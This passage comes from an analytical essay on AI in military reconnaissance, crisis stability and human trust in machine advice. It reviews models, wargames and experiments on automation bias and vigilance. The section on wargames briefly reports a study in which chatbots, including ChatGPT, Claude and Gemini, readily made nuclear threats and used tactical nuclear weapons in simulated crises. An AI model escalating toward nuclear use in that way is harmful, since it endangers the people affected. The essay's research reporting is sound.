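Red can also offset Blue's faster sensing with greater numbers. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses Lanchester's square law, a First World War model in which a force's strength equals the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's example, in which 300 advanced fighters, each able to destroy nine opponents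 for every one lost, face 950 cheap drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. By the same law, if faster sensing made every Blue unit nine times as effective, Red could cancel the advantage with three times as many units. The law assumes that every unit can find and fire at every enemy unit, which is roughly true of aircraft in open sky but much less true of soldiers in a wood.

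### Cheap prediction, scarce judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) use economics to answer the case for speed. They divide a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, lists as data about a situation, prediction from those data, judgment about what to do given goals and values, and action. Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. When an input becomes cheaper, people use more of it and want more of its complements, as cheap printers increase the demand for ink. Good data and clear judgment complement prediction, so they become more valuable, but both tend to be scarce in war.

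The launcher shows how prediction and judgment differ. Suppose the software gives an 80 percent probability that the object is a launcher. The commander should strike if

p > C / (C + M)

where p is that probability, C is the harm from striking something else and M is the harm from letting a real launcher go. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent and the commander should strike. If hitting the wrong object would be nine times as bad, perhaps because it might be a bus, the threshold is 90 percent and the commander should wait. The software's prediction is the same in both cases. Somebody has to supply C and M, and a faster detector makes that person do it more often and with less time.

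Goldfarb and Lindsay call AI's overall effect on decisions "indeterminate", in a passage quoted by the technology news site OODA Loop. An army can make many more predictions without performing better. They also expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complicated, because staff must manage data and coordinate judgment across many kinds of task. They expect opponents to attack both the data and the judgment. They predict uncertainty, organisational friction and "chronic controversy" rather than quick robotic wars, according to the abstract reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022).

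They wrote before headquarters had language models that propose courses of action. Such a model supplies judgment in their sense, as well as prediction, only if it also determines how bad each kind of error would be, though it can seem to supply judgment without doing so. A commander who accepts its ranking of the options also accepts whatever weights its developers and training data gave those errors, usually without seeing the weights. These models therefore make it easier to skip the judgment, but the choice between C and M remains.

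*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, presents a compatible view of staff work. Pfaff argues that AI speeds up existing procedures and also moves mental work between people and machines, so staff spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging how uncertain it is. If analysts did spend 97 percent of their time gathering data, as Cukor recalled, this shift could greatly improve the quality of a headquarters' orientation even if it decided no faster than before. A commander who used all the saved time to shorten the decision cycle would lose that improvement.

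Burdette and colleagues add that one headquarters with excellent software may still not know enough to direct everything, because headquarters and forward units each know things the other does not. According to ScienceBlog's account, AI helps both reason better with the information they have but doesn't remove this difference. Burdette's team therefore expects mission command to survive. Under this practice, senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them.

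### Finding invites hiding

In 1996, General Fogleman predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved. Admiral William Owens made a similar forecast a few years later. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that neither prediction had come true despite great progress in computing, and that technologies of misdirection seemed to be winning. They suggested that deception might prove to be the most important military use of AI.

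In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist doubts that more sensors will eventually make a battlefield transparent. One of his two main reasons, according to Lin's (2025) review of the book, is that the data may be unreliable, since sensors fail and opponents plant false information. An analyst then needs a theory of which data to ignore, and cannot get that theory from the same data.

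The other reason is mathematical. Suppose three sensors each record the same ten vehicles, and software must work out which sightings belong to the same vehicle. There are about 13 trillion ways to match them, and with twenty vehicles there are about 6 × 10³⁶. Computers can match sightings from two sensors easily, but finding the best match among three or more is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most specialists believe none exists. Each extra sensor can rule out some false pictures of the battlefield, but it also adds to the computation.

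Lin notes two limits to this argument. The result concerns the worst cases, and software may do well on the cases that commanders usually meet. Engineers can also settle for an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing. A nearly correct picture is enough for a commander who wants to block a road, but not for an attacker who must destroy every nuclear launcher. An opponent who deploys decoys is also trying to make an ordinary case hard, so a system's average performance in peacetime may be a poor guide to its performance in war.

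Burdette and colleagues describe "fog of war machines" that such an opponent might build. These programs would plan deception as battle-management software plans attacks. According to ScienceBlog, their tasks would include directing swarms of physical and electronic decoys, moving troops when no satellite is overhead, generating false radio traffic, and letting the other side see some real forces when that would add to the confusion. Past deceptions often depended on a few talented amateurs, but software could make deception routine. A library record lists Geist among the report's seven authors, so its agreement with his book is not independent confirmation.

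Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops are already learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feed junk data to an opponent's software and swamp its computers with noise. Their commanders also drill them to notice when their own machines are wrong.

A state hiding its launchers has one lasting advantage over an attacker, because it knows its own launchers and can test decoys and camouflage against simulated attacks, while the attacker must plan without knowing what it will face. Lin gives earlier examples of forces adapting to new threats. When radar made bombers detectable, their crews flew low, jammed the radar and released chaff, strips of material that produce false echoes. Missile designers responded to missile defences by putting several warheads on each missile.

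But advocates of hiding tend to understate how much it restricts a force. Red's columns survive by spreading out, moving only between satellite passes and keeping off the radio, and a force doing this can hardly mass for an attack. Blue may then hold the initiative without having found very much, because Red is choosing its moves to avoid detection. Decoys also cost money and need crews. Which side gains depends on the cost of an extra sensor compared with that of an extra decoy, and on whether Red needs to move at all. Hiding restricts an attacker who must cross open ground or water far more than a defender who can sit still under nets.

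### The fear of surprise attack

Striking sooner is usually an advantage in a battle that has already begun, but in a crisis it gives both sides a reason to start a war that neither wants. The economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same.

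A simple rule captures one side of this. Suppose a state believes that its opponent will strike with probability q. If the state strikes first, it suffers a loss F, because some of the opponent's weapons survive and hit back. If it waits and the opponent strikes, it suffers a larger loss S. If it waits and nothing happens, it loses nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of q × S, and striking first is the smaller loss when

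q > F / S

With F = 50 and S = 100, the state should strike only if it thinks an attack is more likely than not. If better tracking lets it destroy most of the opponent's launchers before they fire, so that F falls to 10, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The state is no more hostile than before, but it should now strike if it sees a one-in-five chance of attack, when previously it would have waited.

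A state that learns its rival can track its missile launchers has reason to raise its estimate of the chance of attack, even if the rival's intentions have not changed. It may respond by preparing to launch as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles (launch on warning), or by allowing local commanders to fire without further orders (pre-delegation). These measures make the rival more nervous.

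A lower threshold also makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a state thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an attack is under way. Its warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack rises to about 17 percent, by the same calculation used earlier for launcher alerts. A state with a threshold of 50 percent would wait for more evidence, while one with a threshold of 10 percent would fire.

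The rule reduces a nuclear war to a number, leaves out leaders who would refuse to start one at any odds, and gives no value to an hour of negotiation. But it is useful because it separates the effects of tracking, warning and belief, which arguments about "speed" often mix together. Horowitz similarly defines strategic stability as a condition in which war happens only if a side deliberately chooses it, not because either side feels pressure to strike first.

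### When better warning calms a crisis

Sensors can also raise the threshold. If a state can see an attack coming in time to move its launchers and get its bombers into the air, the attack does less damage. If S falls from 100 to 40 and F is 10, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.25. If F is 50, striking first is worse than absorbing the attack, so no level of suspicion justifies it. Better observation can also reduce q, because a state that can watch its rival's bases can see that nothing unusual is going on. But a satellite that provides this reassurance can also find targets, and the state beneath it cannot tell which purpose it serves.

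Warning software might also give leaders more time. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and Horowitz suggests that recognizing a launch faster could leave leaders more of that time to decide. They could then reason more carefully instead of relying on a quick impression.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that the software would save time overall. Because one false detection could start a nuclear war, someone must check the software's report. If the software saves three minutes and people need five to confirm its answer, they have two minutes less than before. Checking is harder when the software is opaque, because people cannot easily see how it reached its answer. The software also makes mistakes that a person would not, so staff cannot rely on their sense of what a plausible error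 looks like. The objection is weaker if staff would have had to check the older system's reports just as thoroughly, because the software would then save the full three minutes.

A more accurate alarm is harder to doubt when it is wrong. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate in the example above from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack rises to about 91 percent, well above either threshold. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the warning and reported a malfunction to his superiors. An officer whose system had been right for twenty years would find it much harder to do the same. Armed forces also cannot measure such a system's error rates properly, because engineers would have to train and test it on simulated attacks.

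Horowitz expects this danger to change as people gain experience. People often trust new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and eventually about as much as it deserves. As an example of too little trust, he cites Union generals in the American Civil War who kept their soldiers on muzzle-loading weapons although breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready. He thinks a little too much distrust might be a useful safeguard in nuclear warning.

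### Can sensors find mobile missiles?

Whether F can fall from 50 to 10 depends mostly on missile submarines and mobile launchers, which survive by being hard to find. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors were making such forces easier to find and destroy, while more accurate weapons were eroding the protection of hardened silos. Other writers have since given AI a larger role in the argument. Lin's review quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control negotiator, who warned that ubiquitous sensing and big-data analysis might let adversaries reliably detect even moving missiles. It also quotes James Johnson, who thinks AI could make the hunt for these forces faster, cheaper and more effective.

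In one scheme that has raised concern, drones would watch roads continuously while software combined their video with satellite images and intercepted signals. At sea, fixed sensors would listen in narrow passages such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

Horowitz replies that knowing where a launcher is at a given moment is not enough to destroy it. The attacker must track all the launchers at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move. After half an hour, a launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres if it could go in every direction. After five minutes the area is only 35 square kilometres. Speed therefore matters more against this target than against almost any other, because the search area grows with the square of the delay.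 But the delay includes the weapon's flight time, which faster image analysis cannot shorten. Submarines pose a different problem because radio and light travel poorly under water, and Horowitz doubts that small underwater drones would have the power and communications to follow a submarine in real time.

The attacker would also need extremely high reliability. If a state has 100 launchers and the attacker destroys each with a probability of 90 percent, ten will survive on average. At 99 percent, one survives on average, and the chance that none does is only 37 percent. That last figure assumes independent failures. If one kind of decoy or camouflage can fool every sensor, the attacker becomes more likely either to destroy all the launchers or to miss a large share of them, and it cannot rehearse the attack to find out which will happen.

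Those who fear better tracking can answer that F falls with every launcher destroyed, so an attack could be tempting even if it missed some. That is true if losses are roughly proportional to the number of missiles that survive. But if ten missiles are enough to destroy ten cities, F stays close to its old value until the attacker finds nearly all the launchers. Much of the dispute is about how losses depend on the number of surviving missiles, which sensors cannot determine.

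A surprise attack in peacetime would require almost no tracking. Pimpale observes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a post on a personal blog, that most mobile launchers sit in known garrisons during peacetime, which would leave only a few submarines at unknown positions. A state can reduce this danger by sending its launchers into the countryside when a crisis begins, but its rival may see that as preparation to fire.

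Governments may fear that their nuclear arsenals can be tracked, and act on that fear, long before the tracking works. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND warned that faster intelligence analysis could convince states that their arsenals were vulnerable. Horowitz likewise thinks that a state's use of AI will depend mainly on how confident it is that its forces could survive an attack and retaliate. A state with that confidence has little reason to hand nuclear functions to unreliable software. He suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted, but treats this as an open empirical question.

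Speed in a conventional war could create the same pressure even if the faster side makes no attempt to find nuclear weapons. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a Vox article (Keating, 2026), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says that if the United States used AI to win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would face pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Horowitz is less worried, because nuclear war plans already account for sudden conventional defeat, but he notes that the danger grows if the same command networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

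### What wargames add

Nobody has observed a war between nuclear powers with machine-speed sensors on both sides, so researchers use wargames to study one. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the data from such games are essentially about people, including their professional beliefs and tolerance for risk. A game can therefore show how officials might respond to a fast machine, but not how accurate the machine would be.

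*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame about a conventional conflict in which the players had AI and autonomous systems. Players could set how much their systems did without approval, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

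Using an autonomy setting as a signal resembles a tactic from the game of chicken, in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window to prove that he cannot swerve. Keating describes a 2019 paper by Horowitz that applies the idea to the Cuban missile crisis. If President Kennedy had convinced Moscow that his ships would fire automatically on any vessel that ran the blockade, the threat might have been more credible, but he would have had to trust the machines not to misread an ambiguous incident. But an opponent can see a missing steering wheel more easily than a software setting. If the opponent doesn't believe the setting is in place, it won't deter him, and the side that chose it still loses the chance to reconsider.

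The unintended escalation in the RAND game is what the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre has called a "flash war". He compares it to the stock-market crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. A stock exchange can halt trading, but no higher authority can halt two navies in a crisis.

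Wong and colleagues call their study exploratory and recommend games with more scenarios. A single game has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the same players would have escalated with slower systems, or how often other players would escalate.

Keating took part in a more recent game, which the Hoover Institution ran in the autumn of 2025. The players were congressional and other policy staff and China specialists from both US parties. Keating's team played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, advising President Xi during a confrontation near Taiwan. A naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI hub that could tell friend from foe, coordinate the defences of every ship in the area and fire faster than any person. The hub had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. The team switched it on but required human approval before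 it fired. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing US personnel, and the two countries came close to war.

All the groups in the game chose to require human approval and kept that requirement however dangerous the crisis became. This suggests some resistance to handing over control, at least among Washington policy specialists who were not in real danger. The malfunction appears to have been scripted, so it is not evidence of how likely such a failure is. The accuracy figure deserves more attention than Keating's team seems to have given it. If it referred to telling friend from foe, the hub would misidentify about five of every hundred ships and aircraft, in waters that the scenario had filled with both.

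Neither game isolates the effect of faster reconnaissance, because the machines in both could also use force. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) came closer in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game so that some vehicles had AI that improved their crews' awareness of the situation, and set companies of US and Russian vehicles against each other. However, the researchers in such a game decide beforehand how well the sensing works, so the game can show what a company would do with good information but not whether the information would be good.

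Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models. Keating reports that in a February 2026 King's College London study, chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were extremely likely to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons in simulated crises. Schneider has found similar results in her own games, but other researchers have found that suitable instructions make the models less likely to escalate. These games don't meet Schneider's definition, which requires human players, and they are relevant to reconnaissance mainly when a headquarters uses a language model to interpret an opponent's movements.

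A better test of speed would randomly assign teams to receive either rapid machine sensing or slower reports, and keep everything else the same. The method is practicable. In early 2023, the research institute CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial for *Algorithmic Stability*, with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. But the trial varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI, not how quickly their own sensor reports arrived.

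## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Psychologists and political scientists have run several controlled experiments on people who receive advice from a machine. Participants usually judge a picture or a report, and the researchers control whether a recommendation comes from software or a person and whether it is right. The experiments can therefore measure automation bias and algorithm aversion directly, although the labels on some published rates overstate what was measured.

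### A second opinion on an aircraft

The largest experiment on a military task had 9,000 participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy's, using a guide to the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to look and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they read a recommendation from a "team member" and could change their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested.

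Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching varied with a person's AI background, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The estimates are least certain for people with the most background, because only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. AI background also explains little about whether any one person will switch. The main statistical models include several other factors and still account for at most about 2 percent of the variation in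 switching.

People who had misidentified every practice aircraft switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores. More people switched on advice from a well-tested human analyst than from a well-tested algorithm, but when the adviser was still being tested, more switched on advice from the algorithm. People with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to how thoroughly the algorithm had been tested, while people with more trust followed the well-tested version more often.

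Switching measures willingness to defer, which is different from automation bias, because people also switch when good advice corrects a mistake. The task also makes the switching rates hard to interpret. Participants averaged 53 percent in practice, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to want help. But the researchers had randomised the advice, which participants had no way of knowing. It was right only about half the time, so anyone who could tell the aircraft apart would have done best to ignore it.

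### Cadets compared with the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Those people had answered in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of that year.

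The cadets switched at a rate of 0.065 and the public at 0.116, but the paper's descriptive tables give 0.14 and 0.23 for what appears to be the same measure, without explaining the difference. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would lower the cadets' 0.14 only to about 0.12, which is not enough to explain it. In both pairs of figures, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public, so the comparison is more reliable than either rate.

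Kahn and colleagues then looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the recommendation. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. About half of the rounds contained correct advice, so participants could not make this error in them. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a model to estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

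The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful because, judging by the counts, the researchers seem to have included every easy round with AI advice, even when the participant already agreed with it. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would never need to switch, and so would appear to reject good advice in about half of all rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. If it also counts agreement as rejection, it is almost useless for measuring aversion.

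Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still being tested (0.085 against 0.046), while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets base their trust on evidence of reliability, which is sensible. But the well-tested adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other, so the description alone changed the cadets' behaviour. A supplier could describe a poor product in the same reassuring way.

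Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as evidence that training works. But the researchers did not assign anyone to receive training or go without it, and the groups differed in other ways. The cadets scored 77 percent in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. A larger share of the cadets were men, and the cadets took the test three years later. The gap in test results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, AI background and attitudes to AI. However, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

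### When the advice concerns a strike

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). A University of Haifa project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025), describes simulated scenarios in which participants would assess intelligence about targets from either an AI or human analysts.

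Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve strikes when human intelligence officers provided the information, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

Civilian harm could have this effect even if officers distrust machines no more in grave cases than in others. As with the launcher, a commander needs more certainty when a mistaken strike would do more harm. Suppose officers believe that human analysts are right 90 percent of the time and the software 80 percent. If a mistaken strike would be exactly as bad as letting a real target go, officers need 50 percent certainty and should approve both targets. If it would be five times as bad, they need 83 percent and should approve only the human analyst's target,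 even though their opinion of the software is the same.

It is also unclear whether the officers' reluctance was a mistake, and so whether it counts as algorithm aversion, because comparing approval rates cannot show whether the software deserved as much trust as the analysts. Similarly, the finding of no automation bias means only that officers did not defer more to the machine than to people. They could still have approved bad targets from both sources equally often.

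Removing the gap with more information is an improvement only if the information helps officers tell good targets from bad ones. According to the abstract, explanations led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, which is encouraging, but Shereshevsky himself warns that this is one study with clear limitations. Soldiers taking part in research may also be more careful than soldiers with a queue to clear, such as the artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept".

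### When people can see for themselves

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 cadets and trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on reconnaissance. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, showing a person with a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in another. Participants could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders required them to positively identify hostile intent first. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

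Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong. If right and wrong labels were about equally common, ignoring them was also a reasonable strategy.

However, participants often misjudged what they saw. If the published results come from a standard logit model, which converts scores into probabilities, participants made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when the person in the sharper clips held a rifle, but only 29 percent of the time when the person held a camera, because they usually fired. Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors, but the study found no sign that they did. In the gun-or-phone clips, participants were right about 95 percent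 of the time, so labels could not have helped much.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect that an army would care a great deal about, such as preventing one wrongful shooting in ten. For one set of clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error allowed a change of about 10 percentage points in either direction for decisions that were otherwise evenly balanced.

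### What professionals do with advice

Experienced professionals may use advice less than students or the public do, even when it is good. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating quantities from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result, which is algorithm aversion. These professionals worked in US national security, so the finding is relevant to intelligence work.

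Hood (2023), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals performed cognitive tasks more accurately when AI agents explained their recommendations better. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts were more likely to accept recommendations when the AI varied how it presented them each time, which suggests that presentation can affect acceptance even if the quality of the advice stays the same. The recommendations concerned settings on a user interface, so the experiment doesn't show how analysts respond when software identifies an object as a launcher. Few controlled experiments have tested working intelligence analysts in that situation.

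Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports survey findings that US service members' trust in AI-enabled military technology depends on its technical features, its perceived effectiveness and the oversight of its use. Such surveys can help explain why soldiers welcome or resist a system, but Hood's professionals did better with tools they used reluctantly, so stated trust is a poor substitute for measured performance.

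### Whether the pair beats its better member

A person and a machine together may do worse than one of them alone if the person sometimes follows bad advice and sometimes rejects good advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

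Suppose, for example, that software classifies 90 percent of objects correctly, an analyst classifies 80 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. With two possible answers, they disagree about 26 percent of the objects, and the software is right in 69 percent of those disagreements. If the analyst settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair is 85 percent accurate, better than the analyst alone but worse than the software alone. To beat the software, the analyst must pick the right answer in more than 69 percent of disagreements. That requires knowing when the software is likely to be wrong, as well as being good at the task.

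The pooled results fit this account. Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse on tasks of choosing an answer than on tasks of creating something, such as a text or image. Reviewing alerts is a choosing task, so an accurate detector might do better alone on familiar images. Fog, new terrain or camouflage may make the detector less accurate than the analyst, who then has to notice the change. Armed forces also have reasons for human review other than average accuracy, such as legal responsibility for a strike.

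*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger and colleagues, 2025), a later reanalysis of the same research, is more hopeful. It found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. The pairs did relatively better in experiments that gave feedback, and explanations from the AI seemed useful mainly when feedback came with them. The experiments were not designed to test this, so other differences between them may be responsible. The finding makes sense, though, because people can hardly learn when to doubt a machine if they never discover its mistakes. In reconnaissance, analysts may wait days for confirmation that an object was a launcher, or never receive it.

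### Why the findings point in different directions

The experiments differ in design, and these differences would produce different results even if the same people took part in all of them. So the experiments do not show one fixed human tendency to trust or distrust machines.

In the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Logg and colleagues found that people value an algorithm less when it competes with their own estimate, so this order probably reduced automation bias. An analyst using the Maven Smart System sees a yellow box around an object before forming an independent opinion, and may follow the machine more readily than a cadet did.

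People's responses to machine advice may also depend on what they can check for themselves. The Australian trainees watched the person they might shoot, and the labels made no detectable difference. The Israeli participants had to judge information supplied by someone else, and its source and detail mattered a great deal. In a military headquarters, an analyst with the drone video can compare a label with the picture, but a commander who receives a list of nominations often sees only a summary, so the two may respond differently to the same software.

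None of these military studies cleanly isolates the effect of time pressure. Members of the public switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder aircraft rounds, but those rounds gave them less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so any of the three could be responsible. Real crews under stress have made errors in both directions, as in the accidents involving the USS Vincennes and Patriot missile batteries.

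The machine's record matters too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft task, the advice was right only half the time, but participants got no feedback in the main rounds that would have shown them this, so their responses mostly reflect the attitudes they brought with them. An analyst who has used a reliable detector for six months, by contrast, has had some reason to stop checking it almost every day.

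### From ten decisions to a twelve-hour shift

The median cadet finished the entire survey, including its questions about AI, in 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video. An analyst who spends 53 seconds on each alert would review about 815 in a twelve-hour shift without a break. A short test can show how people respond to a label, a source or a level of risk, but not how their judgment changes after hundreds of decisions. An error rate that seems low in the test may still produce enough mistakes to do harm over a shift.

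Suppose the reviewers of the launcher alerts confirm all 95 true ones and wrongly confirm false ones at the cadets' error rate of 8.3 percent. They would confirm 83 of the 999 false alerts, and 53 percent of their nominations would be correct. At the public's error rate of 18.2 percent, only 34 percent would be correct. Both figures are far above the software's precision of 9 percent, but many nominations would still be wrong. The cadets' rate also leaves out people who had misidentified the aircraft before they received wrong advice, so the full rate of wrong answers would be higher.

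Reviewers would also reject some real launchers. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. About 9 percent of launcher alerts are real, so if the 16 percent miss rate applied to them, reviewers would discard 15 of the 95 launchers that the software had found, while the software itself had missed only five. But without the software, only one in a thousand of the objects reviewers examined would be a launcher, and they would probably miss a larger share. Detection software may therefore reduce this kind of error, though much of it would remain.

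People also tend to miss more signals after they have been on watch for a while. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. His results, published in 1948, showed that they missed about one in six double steps in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. Most of the decline occurred within the first hour, too early for end-of-day tiredness to explain it. Later researchers have called this the vigilance decrement and found it in many monotonous tasks.

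Automation can make people worse at this kind of monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. Participants who only monitored the engines caught nearly all of the failures. An analyst who must answer messages, update a map and brief an officer while monitoring is closer to the participants with several tasks.

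These failures to notice are omission errors, in which people do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not detect them, because participants saw an aircraft and had to give an answer in every round. In reconnaissance, omissions may be the greater danger. If a detector fails in darkness and sends no alerts, an analyst who relies on it has little reason to open the original video.

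The vigilance experiments do not predict an analyst's error rate. Mackworth's task was deliberately dull, while analysts work with varied images, talk to colleagues and know that lives may depend on what they find, all of which could help them stay alert. But a two-hour laboratory session also leaves out night work, lost sleep and weeks of operations without a day off. A closer test would follow trained analysts through complete shifts, using a detector of realistic accuracy and a set of images in which targets are rare and the researchers know the correct answers.

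## Exercises and trials with robots, sensor networks and targeting staffs

In military exercises, trained crews use real equipment for hours or days, which rarely happens in laboratory experiments. But exercises usually lack a comparison group, and the service that runs an exercise often chooses which results to publish. Exercises can show that a team can do something, but they are much less useful for measuring how often it makes mistakes.

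### How many robots one person can supervise

A partly autonomous robot needs its operator only now and then. Its neglect time is how long it keeps working usefully without attention, and its interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. Together they determine the fan-out, which is the number of robots that one person can supervise:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

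Suppose a scout robot runs alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it runs, the operator can attend to six other robots for 20 seconds each, so the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is seven. If the robot runs alone for 30 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator has time for only one other, and the fan-out is two.

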